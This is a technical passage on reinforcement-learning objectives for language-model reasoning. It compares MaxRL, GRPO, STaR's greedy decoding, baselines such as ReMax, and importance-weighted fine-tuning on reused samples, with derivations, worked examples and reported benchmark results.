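Each term is the probability that k attempts all fail, divided by k. Lowering that probability is the same as raising pass@k, so the gradient is

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The first term is the gradient of expected reward, since pass@1 is the pass rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning thus keeps the first term of the series and drops the rest. To see how much this leaves out, note that ∇pass@k equals k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × ∇p. The series then becomes

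∇log p = [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] × ∇p

The terms in the bracket add up to 1/p, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.9, the sum is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, and the first term makes up 90% of the total. At a pass rate of 0.01, each term is 99% of the one before it, and the first term makes up only 1% of the total.

MaxRL makes N attempts at a question, of which K succeed, and adds up the score functions of the successful ones. REINFORCE divides this sum by N. MaxRL divides it by K, or makes no update if K is zero. The paper proves that the result is, on average, the gradient of the series cut off after N terms:

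1. If at least one attempt succeeds, the successful attempts are independent draws from the posterior over rationales. Their average score function therefore has a mean of ∇log p.
2. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Otherwise the update is zero. The overall mean is thus [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] × ∇log p.
3. Since ∇log p is ∇p / p, this equals {[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] / p} × ∇p.
4. The factor in braces is the sum of the first N terms of 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + ….

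With a single attempt per question, MaxRL and REINFORCE are the same. More attempts give REINFORCE a less noisy estimate of the same objective. In MaxRL, they also bring the objective closer to the logarithm of the probability of success.

In practice, MaxRL subtracts a baseline to reduce noise. It gives each attempt a weight of (reward − average reward) / average reward, averaging over the attempts at that question, and skips questions with no correct attempt. Skipping these questions also drops the baseline for them, and the paper shows that this cuts the series off after N − 1 terms instead of N. The method needs rewards that mark each answer as simply right or wrong. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to graded rewards.

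### Comparing the weights

All of these objectives multiply ∇p by a weight that depends only on the pass rate. The table compares the weights for a hard, a medium and an easy question.

| Objective | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1 / √(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | [1 − (1 − p)¹⁶] / p | 14.9 | 2 | 1.1 |
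| Log-likelihood | 1 / p | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |

GRPO is the only method whose weight rises again for easy questions. With 16 samples, MaxRL gives medium and easy questions almost exactly the weight that the logarithm would, but it gives the hard question only about 15% of the logarithm's weight. *SERA* (2026) shows that because this shortfall differs between questions, the update for a batch can point in a different direction from the gradient of the logarithm. Its remedy is to make more attempts at hard questions and fewer at easy ones, while keeping the total number of attempts the same.

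The GRPO row uses the exact mean and standard deviation. When these are estimated from 16 samples, Davis and Recht's formula gives average weights of about 3.7, 1.9 and 2.8, so GRPO favors the hard question much less than it does in the table. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it a weight of √15, or about 3.9, while MaxRL gives it a weight of 15.

A weight of 100 does not mean that a hard question dominates training, because ∇p is itself small when p is small. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, separate out this effect by writing

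∇p = p × (1 − p) × (average score function of right attempts − average score function of wrong attempts)

If the difference in the last bracket is about the same size for every question, a question's pull on the model is its weight times p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. Under expected reward, the pulls at pass rates of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 are about 0.01, 0.25 and 0.09, so questions of medium difficulty have the most pull. Under the logarithm, the pull is 1 − p, which gives 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1 at the same pass rates. For MaxRL with 16 samples, the pulls are about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.1.

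### Experiments with MaxRL

The MaxRL paper compares these objectives in four settings. In each, training takes one step per batch of fresh samples, so reused data cannot affect the comparison.

#### Image classification

The first setting has no rationales, so the logarithm's gradient can be computed exactly. A ResNet-50 network was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The sampling methods drew categories at random from the network's predictions and gave a reward of 1 for each correct draw. With at least 1,024 draws per image, MaxRL performed about as well as exact training on the logarithm. GRPO improved with more draws but still did worse. REINFORCE with a baseline barely learned, with pass rates still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps.

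The result confirms that MaxRL approaches the logarithm, but it is weaker evidence about the balance between easy and hard questions. The untrained network's pass rate, p, averaged about 0.001. As long as all the images are about equally hard, dividing by p mainly makes the steps about 1,000 times longer. The researchers tried learning rates of up to 1.0 and used 0.1 for every method, so the highest rate they tried would have made REINFORCE's steps only ten times longer. They note that the failure may be due to starting from an untrained network.

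#### Mazes

In the second setting, a language model with 3 million parameters wrote a list of moves through a 17 × 17 maze. It first learned the format from example solutions, then trained on a million different mazes, so it had little chance to memorize them. The number of attempts per maze ranged from 4 to 128. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline did worse with 128 attempts than MaxRL did with 4, and GRPO did worse with 128 than MaxRL did with 16. These rankings held at every k tested.

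#### School math problems

The third setting used a small fixed dataset, GSM8K. SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, which has 360 million parameters, was trained on it for up to 50 passes, with 128 attempts per question. The table gives these results and those from a lower-compute version of the maze experiment, also with 128 attempts. The PKPO method trains directly on pass@k, here with k = 16.

| Score in % | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
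|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out baseline | not reported | not reported | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, the methods differ by less than six points when the model has one attempt, but by about 35 points when it has 1,024. The pass rates on individual training questions help explain why. Under GRPO and REINFORCE, the model ended up solving most questions almost every time or almost never, so extra attempts added little. Under MaxRL, the pass rates stayed spread out. The model solved more of the training questions at least once, and those questions could keep contributing to the updates.

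GRPO and REINFORCE reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook them only after about 30, so a shorter experiment would have favored them.

PKPO's results are harder to explain by the objective alone. PKPO was trained on pass@16, yet MaxRL scored higher on pass@16, by 60.3% to 53.6% on GSM8K and 92.2% to 76.7% on the mazes. MaxRL also scored higher than REINFORCE on pass@1, which REINFORCE trains on directly. Training directly on a measure is evidently not always the best way to raise it. The paper suggests that MaxRL does better because it combines the signals from many values of k, but does not test this.

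#### Larger language models

The last setting, which is the closest to current practice, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 math problems, with 16 attempts per problem. On four test sets, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. It also had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the original model in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k.

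That saving requires a perfect checker to pick out the right attempt. Without one, a program can take the most common answer among many attempts. With this method, the 4B model trained with MaxRL scored 14.0% on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, compared with 7.0% for GRPO. The other gains were small. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, MaxRL scored 26.7% and GRPO scored 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

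### Is the logarithm the better objective?

The MaxRL paper argues that maximum likelihood is the principled choice and expected reward only a workaround. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function of the pass rate over the pass rate itself. With one question, maximizing any increasing function of the pass rate is equivalent to maximizing the pass rate. With many questions, a sufficiently flexible model maximizes all of these functions by answering every question correctly every time. They compare the choice to that between logistic loss and hinge loss for classifiers, where the better loss depends on the task.

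They also question whether the logarithm is a likelihood. Maximum likelihood makes the observed data as probable as possible, but a question may have many acceptable responses, and the objective requires the model to give only one of them. In their view, the likelihood interpretation holds only if there is a single correct response. *CurveRL* (2026) similarly describes MaxRL's use of maximum likelihood as heuristic, and proposes weights that depend on how pass rates are distributed across the dataset.

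This objection does not hold for some tasks if the rationale is treated as a latent variable. When a math problem has one reference answer, for example, log p(y | x) is the log-likelihood of that answer, however many rationales lead to it. The objection is stronger for tasks such as programming, where many programs can pass the tests and the dataset does not single one out. The mazes may also have several valid paths, but MaxRL did well on them anyway, so its success does not seem to depend on the likelihood interpretation.

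MaxRL's results are consistent with Davis and Recht's argument about the shared maximum, because none of the models reached that maximum. Davis and Recht acknowledge that the choice of function may affect how training proceeds. The practical question is which weighting gives the best model after a limited number of steps.

#### One step or many

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies this weighting mathematically, without training any models. It defines a family of objectives that weight each question by 1/p^γ. Setting γ to 0 gives expected reward, 1 gives the logarithm, and values above 1 favor hard questions even more strongly. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) also varies the objective between expected reward and the logarithm, using a temperature instead of γ.

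A larger weight also makes the update larger, so at a fixed learning rate a method may look better only because it takes bigger steps. Zheng therefore compares the objectives at equal step length. The best γ then depends on how success is measured, how easily each question's pass rate changes, and how noisy the updates are.

For pass@1, the best γ for a single small step is always 0, because the gradient of expected reward is by definition the direction in which the average pass rate rises fastest. Any advantage of the logarithm at pass@1 must therefore build up over many steps. MaxRL's slow start on GSM8K and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 run both fit this. In the Qwen3 run, MaxRL at first trailed GRPO at pass@1 and later overtook it.

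The noise comes from relying on very few successes. Suppose one of 16 attempts at a question is correct. Expected reward multiplies that attempt's score function by 1/16. MaxRL multiplies it by 1, the same weight it would give the average of 16 correct attempts, and Zheng's formula with γ = 2 multiplies it by 8.5. A single sample gives a poor estimate of the average direction, so the more an objective favors hard questions, the more noise it adds.

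#### When hard questions get in the way

Extra weight on hard questions can also reduce pass@1 directly. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) examines why training on pass@k sometimes raises pass@k but lowers pass@1. For any one question, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point the same way. The conflict arises because all questions share parameters, so a change that helps with one question may hurt another.

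Suppose a model has a single adjustable parameter. Raising it increases the pass rate of an easy question, now 0.9, by 0.10 per unit and lowers that of a hard question, now 0.01, by 0.01 per unit. Training on expected reward adds these changes to get +0.09, so it raises the parameter. Taking the logarithm of each pass rate multiplies the changes by 1.1 and 100, which gives 0.11 − 1.00 = −0.89. Training then lowers the parameter, and the easy question's pass rate falls ten times as much as the hard question's rises. With MaxRL's weights for 16 samples, the sum is about −0.04, so training still lowers the parameter.

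Barakat and colleagues proved that a step on pass@k can lower pass@1 in this way, and illustrated the effect with language models on math and programming tasks. The logarithm's gradient is a weighted sum of pass@k gradients, so following it carries the same risk. The damage depends on whether the hard questions in a dataset conflict with the rest. In MaxRL's experiments they apparently did not conflict enough to matter, since pass@1 rose as well.

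#### A middle course

Decugis and colleagues tested a range of weights on larger models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, in programming, math and software engineering. They multiplied the expected-reward weight by a power of the failure rate, 1 − p. Raising the power moves the strongest pull from medium questions towards harder ones. Pass@100 was highest when the pull was strongest at pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4. The pull is strongest at a pass rate of 0.5 for expected reward, about 0.16 for MaxRL with 16 samples, and close to zero for the exact logarithm.

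This favors hard questions more than expected reward does, but less than the logarithm does. The best emphasis may also change during training, as hard questions become easy. Decugis and colleagues therefore proposed FADE, which adjusts the weights according to the model's current pass rates and the randomness of its output. At every k they tested on a programming benchmark, FADE outperformed the best fixed weights they had found.

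## What greedy decoding does to the gradient estimate

The methods compared so far all sample rationales from the model at random. STaR instead decodes greedily, so a given model always writes the same rationale for a given question. This removes the sampling variance, as Zelikman and colleagues intended. It also introduces a bias, which they acknowledged but did not measure, because it uses a single rationale in place of the average over all the rationales the model could write.

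### What greedy decoding selects

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable rationale, because it picks each token without regard to what can follow. Suppose the first word of a model's solution is "First" with probability 0.6 or "Let" with probability 0.4. After "First" there are two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5, so each complete text has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. After "Let", one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete text has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "First" and misses the most probable text.

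The STaR paper describes decoding rationales greedily in its method but refers to a "low sampling temperature" in its discussion. The difference is probably small, because sampling at a low temperature is almost the same as greedy decoding, even over a long text. For example, a model that samples 100 tokens, each from two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, would pick the more probable token every time in only about 3 of every 100,000 attempts. At temperature 0.5 this would happen in 29% of attempts, and at 0.2 in more than 99%.

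### The two example questions

In questions A and B, each rationale counts as a single choice, so greedy decoding picks the most probable one. In both questions this is r1, with probability 0.5.

For question A, greedy decoding produces r1, which leads to a wrong answer, so the filter removes it and the update is zero, even though half of all random samples would be correct. The true gradient is (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10), which would lower the probability of r1 and raise those of r2 and r3. Decoding again does not help, because the same model produces r1 every time.

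For question B, greedy decoding always picks r1, which leads to the right answer, so the update is always r1's score function, (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). The true gradient is (0.10, 0.06, −0.16). The greedy update has the right sign for r1 and r3 but the wrong sign for r2, a correct rationale that should become more probable.

Temperatures between 0 and 1 give a milder form of the same bias. The table shows the average update to the logits of r1, r2 and r3 at four temperatures.

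| Sampling temperature | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.50, −0.30, −0.20) |
| 0.5 | (−0.17, 0.13, 0.04) | (0.21, −0.03, −0.18) |
| 1 (true gradient) | (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.06, −0.16) |
| 2 | (−0.29, 0.15, 0.15) | (0.05, 0.10, −0.15) |

At temperature 0.5, the update still pushes r2 down slightly in question B, and in question A it gives r3 less than half the push it should. At temperature 2, the bias reverses, and the less probable of the two correct rationales gains more than it should.

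Greedy decoding also changes how much weight each question gets. Under sampling, a question enters the training set with a probability equal to its pass rate, but under greedy decoding it enters either always or never. Question A, with a pass rate of 0.5, gets no weight, and question B, with a pass rate of 0.8, gets full weight. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) criticize STaR for this in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, describing the bias across questions of different difficulty as severe.

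### Bias against variance

A single greedy rationale can still give a better estimate than a single random one. A fair comparison uses the average squared distance from the true gradient, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. This error is 0.29 with greedy decoding and 0.38 with one random sample for question B, and 0.095 and 0.335 respectively for question A. The greedy estimate for question A is zero, which is closer to the true gradient than a typical random estimate.

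Averaging at least two random samples for question B, or at least four for question A, gives a smaller error than greedy decoding, whose error stays the same however many times the model tries. STaR makes one attempt per question per round, the case that most favors greedy decoding. Over many rounds, however, the random errors from sampling largely cancel out, while the bias from greedy decoding stays in the same direction.

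For question B, the bias reinforces itself. Adding the greedy update to the logits raises the probability of r1 from 0.50 to 0.68 and lowers that of r2 from 0.30 to 0.18, so r1 becomes more firmly the model's greedy choice. The pass rate rises from 0.80 to 0.86. A step of the same length along the true gradient would raise the pass rate to 0.90 and leave r2 slightly more probable than before.

Repeating greedy steps would still bring question B's pass rate to 1, because r1 is right, but the model would stop producing r2. This may not matter if people only use the model with greedy decoding, but it does if they draw many samples per question or if the approach in r2 is the one that works on a different question.

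The model can improve on question A only by training on other questions. Because all the questions share the model's parameters, this training may make r1 less likely or r2 more likely until greedy decoding picks a correct rationale. Something like this must have happened in the original experiments, since the share of GSM8K problems included in STaR's training set grew from a few percent to 25%. The possible improvement depends on how much the questions have in common.

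### Evidence on temperature

Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to get more training data. They report, without giving scores, that the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained on STaR's usual rationales. At higher temperatures, more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. On the addition task, the written working became nonsense and the model stopped improving.

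Greedy decoding seems to have helped by filtering out reasoning to which the model assigned low probability. The filter for correct answers doesn't remove lucky guesses, and on CommonsenseQA, with five options per question, about one random guess in five passes it. This result is not evidence that greedy decoding estimates the gradient better. The indicator reward depends only on the answer, so the true policy gradient would also reinforce a lucky guess.

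A better model makes fewer lucky guesses. Phan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with PaLM 2-M, a much stronger model than GPT-J. They also saw right answers with faulty reasoning, but the model still improved on most tasks. On GSM8K, their method, TRICE, reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for STaR and 58.6% for training on rationales written by people. This shows that random sampling need not ruin the training data, but TRICE also draws new rationales at every step and uses a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to temperature.

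#### Faster learning at low temperature

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *RL-STaR* that lower temperatures made STaR converge faster. They trained small models on artificial tasks, such as converting a number into binary in three steps, and varied the temperature around a default of 0.5. They advise balancing convergence speed against output variety.

Greedy decoding is unlikely to go wrong in their setup, because each question has one correct chain of steps and the models begin with some preference for the correct step. In one version of the binary task, each step has eight possible outcomes. The correct one starts with a probability of 0.3 and each of the others with 0.1. Random samples then reach the right answer only about 13% of the time, but greedy decoding would reach it every time. The setup has neither a second correct rationale for greedy decoding to miss, as in question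 B, nor a wrong rationale that it would keep choosing, as in question A.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems gave the opposite result. In an experiment from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters learned more slowly with GRPO at temperature 0.6 than at 1.0. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question. At a low temperature the attempts are too similar, and if all of them are right, their rewards don't differ. The same problem can occur when the temperature is too high, because every attempt at a question may be wrong. Filtered fine-tuning doesn't need these differences, so it may tolerate low temperatures better than GRPO.

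#### Variety on hard problems

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) report the most direct recent test of temperature in filtered fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct solutions to programming problems it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They then tested it on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks. The table gives results averaged over the two benchmarks.

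| Source of the training solutions | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 attempts per problem, default temperature | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 attempts, temperature 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| 64 attempts, default temperature | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| 64 attempts, temperature 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 4 attempts, each with a different strategy | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |

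Four attempts at temperature 1.5 produced a better model than 64 at the default temperature, so on these problems variety helped more than extra samples. But raising the temperature had a small effect compared with the method in the last row, where the model first listed several approaches to a problem and then wrote one solution for each, following the approach as an instruction that was left out of the training examples. A higher temperature mainly changes individual tokens, and Gurung and colleagues argue that it need not change the underlying approach.

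The hidden instructions heavily bias the policy-gradient estimate, because the samples come from a different prompt than the one the model trains on. The method still worked best. Even training only on the *incorrect* solutions written this way gave a pass@8 of 5.4%, compared with 2.1% from training on correct solutions sampled at temperature 1.5. An indicator reward would give the incorrect solutions zero weight, so the improvement cannot come from a more accurate estimate of the policy gradient. The model almost never solved these problems, and new approaches help most on such problems, so the result may not hold for easier ones.

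### More samples per question

Several methods reduce the variance without training on greedy rationales. The simplest is to average over more random samples, since averaging over N samples divides the variance by N. Zelikman and colleagues objected that ten samples take about ten times as long to generate as one.

If the total number of samples is fixed, more samples per question also means fewer questions per batch. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the variance for a batch of N questions with G samples each:

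variance = [H + (G − 1) × C] / (N × G)

Here H is the variance of a single-sample estimate, and C is the covariance between two samples for the same question, which arises because all samples for a question share that question's gradient. Suppose H is 1, C is 0.1, and the budget is 1,024 samples. Taking one sample for each of 1,024 questions gives a variance of 1/1,024. Taking four samples for each of 256 questions gives 1.3/1,024, which is 30% higher. For a randomly drawn batch, it is therefore better to add questions than samples per question, unless the extra samples are also used to calculate a baseline.

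Phan and colleagues tested this trade-off by drawing four samples per question at temperature 1 and training on the correct ones. They cut the number of questions per batch to a quarter to keep the amount of computation the same. Accuracy on the training questions rose much more slowly than with TRICE. In the final tests, the method scored lower than TRICE on BIG-Bench Hard (64.6% against 72.8%) but higher on GSM8K (77.9% against 74.7%). Both methods beat STaR, which scored 62.0% and 53.5% respectively.

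### More attempts where they reduce the noise most

Yao and colleagues divided a fixed total number of attempts unevenly among questions. Their method, GVM-RAFT, averages the correct attempts within each question, so extra attempts make a question's contribution more precise without giving it more weight.

If question i has a pass rate of pᵢ and gets nᵢ attempts, about nᵢ × pᵢ of them will be right. Averaging over that many samples gives a variance of at most Gᵢ² / (nᵢ × pᵢ), where Gᵢ is the typical length of the score function for a correct attempt. The total over all questions is smallest when each question's share of the attempts is proportional to

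Gᵢ / √pᵢ

If two questions have the same G and pass rates of 0.04 and 0.64, the square roots of their pass rates are 0.2 and 0.8, so the harder question should get four times as many attempts. With 100 attempts in all, a split of 80 and 20 gives a variance bound of 0.39 × G². An even split gives 0.53 × G², about a third higher.

Following the rule strictly would assign most of the attempts to questions that the model has almost no chance of answering, including some whose reference answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add a term that reduces the number of attempts as the pass rate approaches zero. The program has to estimate p and G from trial attempts, and it updates how attempts are divided among questions every ten training steps.

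RAFT++ is a version of filtered fine-tuning that gives every question the same number of attempts and corrects for the reuse of samples. GVM-RAFT instead divides the attempts unevenly among questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GVM-RAFT averaged almost 40% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for RAFT++. Nearly half of that gain came from AMC23, a small set of competition problems. GVM-RAFT also reached a given accuracy in about half as many update steps with 8 attempts per question, and in a quarter as many with 32. The speedup in computing time is smaller because the step count excludes the trial attempts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, both methods ended at 49.1%, although GVM-RAFT got there faster. GVM-RAFT seems to save training steps more reliably than it improves the final model.

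### The greedy answer as a baseline

Greedy decoding can also reduce variance without causing bias if the model does not train on the greedy text. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) samples one response to each prompt at random and decodes another greedily. It subtracts the greedy response's reward from the sampled response's reward, then multiplies the difference by the score function of the sampled response. The greedy reward is a baseline that depends on the prompt and the parameters but not on the random sample, so the estimate stays unbiased.

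For question B, the greedy rationale is right, so ReMax's baseline is 1. Samples of r1 and r2 have a weight of 1 − 1 = 0 and produce no update. A sample of r3 has a weight of −1 and gives (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). Since r3 comes up one time in five, the average update is (0.10, 0.06, −0.16), which equals the true gradient. This update pushes r2 up, whereas STaR's update from the same greedy rationale pushes it down.

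For question A, the greedy rationale is wrong, so the baseline is 0 and ReMax is the same as plain REINFORCE. The model can still learn from r2 and r3 when it samples them, but the variance is no lower than REINFORCE's. The table compares the average squared error of three methods that each generate two texts per question. It also includes STaR, which generates one greedy text, for reference.

| Method | Question A | Question B |
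|---|---|---|
| Training on the greedy text | 0.095 | 0.291 |
| Two random samples, no baseline | 0.168 | 0.192 |
| ReMax | 0.335 | 0.157 |
| Two random samples, leave-one-out baseline | 0.155 | 0.121 |

With an indicator reward, ReMax's baseline can only be 0 or 1, which is often far from the pass rate. It can increase the variance if the greedy answer is right but most samples are wrong. For example, if the only correct rationale has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong ones have 0.1 each, the greedy baseline raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.54. The leave-one-out baseline does better on both example questions because it gets a second random sample for the same compute as the greedy one.

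ReMax suits the setting it was designed for, in which a model of human preferences gives each response a graded score. Li and colleagues compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a second model to predict the reward. On a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory and ran about 1.6 times as fast because it doesn't use the second model. The leave-one-out baseline doesn't need a second model either.

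Huang and colleagues compared such baselines on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, using Qwen3-4B-Base. The ratio of a single-sample estimate's variance to the squared length of the gradient was about 16,300 for ReMax and 16,700 for the leave-one-out baseline. Accuracy was also close. ReMax scored 82.4% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, while the leave-one-out baseline scored 83.9% and 70.6%. A refined leave-one-out baseline, which gives more weight to attempts with a long score function, lowered the ratio to 13,400 and scored higher than both on each benchmark.

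For question A, the same ratio without any baseline is only 3.5. So the variance that Zelikman and colleagues wanted to avoid is far larger in a real model than in the examples. Even the best of these baselines removes only a modest part of it, and the rest has to average out over large batches and many steps.

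## Many training steps on one set of rationales

Noise averages out over many steps only if the samples keep changing. STaR generates one set of rationales per round and uses it for every training step in that round. Zelikman and colleagues cited PPO as a precedent because it also takes several steps per batch, but STaR reuses its data much more. In the last rounds on GSM8K, each round took 7,912 steps with 8 sequences per step, or about 63,000 sequences, while the training set held fewer than 1,900 rationales. Even if each sequence contained only one rationale, the model trained on every rationale about 34 times.

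### Why only the first step is a policy-gradient step

Let s(r) be the probability of a rationale r under the model that generated the samples, and m(r) its probability under the model being trained. The two are equal at the start of the first round. After one training step, m has changed, but the sampled rationales are still in proportion to s.

Every fine-tuning step on these samples follows, on average, the direction

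Σᵣ [s(r) × R(r) / p] × ∇log m(r)

where p is the pass rate of the sampling model. The gradient of expected reward for the model in training is

Σᵣ m(r) × R(r) × ∇log m(r)

While m and s are equal, the fine-tuning gradient and the policy gradient differ only by the factor p. Once training changes m, fine-tuning still weights the correct rationales by their probabilities under s, while the policy gradient weights them by their probabilities under m.

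In question A, s gives the three rationales probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the correct samples are 60% r2 and 40% r3. With one logit per rationale, each fine-tuning step changes the logits in the direction of the filtered set's proportions, (0, 0.6, 0.4), minus the model's current probabilities. The first step changes the logits by (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which moves the probabilities to about (0.32, 0.43, 0.26). A second step on the same samples changes the logits by (−0.32, 0.17, 0.14). With fresh samples, it would change them by (−0.32, 0.20, 0.12), because r2 would make up 62% of the correct samples.

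This gap is small, but it can grow until the two updates have opposite signs. Suppose training on other questions has moved the model's probabilities to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Training on the old samples now lowers r2's probability, because it is above 0.6. The policy gradient still raises it, as it does for every correct rationale until the pass rate reaches 1.

The two procedures also lead to different final probabilities. If the program drew fresh samples before each of many tiny steps, r2 would keep becoming more likely relative to r3, and the model would reach a pass rate of 0.99 with probabilities of about (0.01, 0.82, 0.17). Fine-tuning on the original samples ends at (0, 0.6, 0.4). In this example, fine-tuning on the original samples preserves more variety than exact policy-gradient training would, provided that the training set contains both correct rationales in the right proportions.

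### A lower bound on expected reward

The later steps still have a connection to expected reward, as Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain with an inequality long known in reinforcement learning. For any positive number u,

u ≥ 1 + log u

The two sides are equal only at u = 1, where the line and the curve touch. The derivation takes three steps.

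1. Write the expected reward of the model in training as an average over the old samples: J = Σᵣ s(r) × [m(r) / s(r)] × R(r).
2. Apply the inequality to the ratio u = m(r) / s(r). This gives J ≥ Σᵣ s(r) × R(r) × [1 + log(m(r) / s(r))].
3. Separate out the part that training can change. The right-hand side equals p × [1 + the average of log m(r) over correct samples − the average of log s(r) over correct samples].

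Fine-tuning maximizes the average of log m(r) over correct samples. The other quantities in the lower bound on expected reward depend only on the sampling model, so fine-tuning on the filtered set raises the bound.

At the start of training, every ratio is 1, so the bound equals the expected reward and its gradient equals the policy gradient. After that, the bound can fall below the expected reward but cannot exceed it. The table shows this for four models on question A.

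| Probabilities of r1, r2, r3 | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.32, 0.43, 0.26 (after one step) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.4 (end of fine-tuning) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The lower bound equals the expected reward before the first step, so if training raises the bound above its starting value, the expected reward also ends up higher than it started, however many steps training takes. This is guaranteed only when the bound is averaged over all possible samples, so training on a particular set of samples may not raise the expected reward. Even when the expected reward rises across the dataset as a whole, the pass rate on an individual question can fall.

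The models in the last two rows both always answer correctly, but the bound is lower for the one that gives r3 almost no probability. If r3's probability fell to zero, the bound would fall to minus infinity while the expected reward stayed at 1. Fine-tuning therefore penalizes losing any correct rationale in the training set, even if the model still always answers correctly.

### Correcting the weights of old samples

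Qin and Springenberg's remedy for the loosening bound is to reweight the samples as training proceeds. They introduce another distribution, q, which they are free to choose, and apply the same inequality to m(r) / q(r):

J ≥ Σᵣ s(r) × [q(r) / s(r)] × R(r) × [1 + log(m(r) / q(r))]

This bound equals the expected reward when m equals q. If q is the sampling model, the result is ordinary fine-tuning. If q is a recent copy of the model in training, the bound stays close to the expected reward. The only change to the training program is that each sample has an importance weight, q(r) / s(r).

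After the first step on question A, with q set to the current model, r2 gets a weight of 0.425 / 0.3 = 1.42 and r3 a weight of 0.256 / 0.2 = 1.28. These weights restore the proportions that fresh samples would have, so the second step is again an exact policy-gradient step.

A rationale's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token rationale 1% more probable, the rationale's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few samples then dominate the update. Qin and Springenberg limit this by clipping the per-token weights to between 0.2 and 1.8 and damping them before combining them. Clipping amounts to a different choice of q, so the objective is still a lower bound, though a looser one.

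#### The comparison with PPO

PPO uses the same ratio, m(r) / s(r), but clips it much more tightly, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2. It stops raising the probability of a sample with an above-average reward once the ratio reaches 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of one with a below-average reward once the ratio reaches 0.8. For question A, these limits correspond to probabilities of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24 and a pass rate of 0.60. The program then draws new samples and continues training. With language models, PPO usually applies the ratio and the limits to each token separately.

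STaR's objective has neither PPO's ratio nor its limit, so it doesn't prevent training on old samples from doubling the probability of r2. PPO is therefore a weak precedent for how STaR reuses data.

#### Tests of importance weighting

Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning texts. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, the weighted version scored 66.7% and ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems. The weighted version also scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (64.1% against 60.6%), and on MATH-500 (94.8% against 94.4%).

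These results provide little evidence about stale samples in STaR. A different model had written the texts, and its probabilities were not available, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting model's probabilities to compute the ratios. The weights therefore measured how far the model had moved from its starting point and could not restore the proportions of an on-policy sample.

In simulated robot control, s could be fitted to the full dataset before filtering, which makes the ratios more meaningful. Weighting raised the score there by 9.6 points on one of seven datasets and by 0 to 2.4 points on the others. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies PPO's idea of limited updates to fine-tuning and uses the weighted method as a baseline. The two methods behaved similarly during training, but the proximal method had better final results.

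### Where fine-tuning on a fixed set ends

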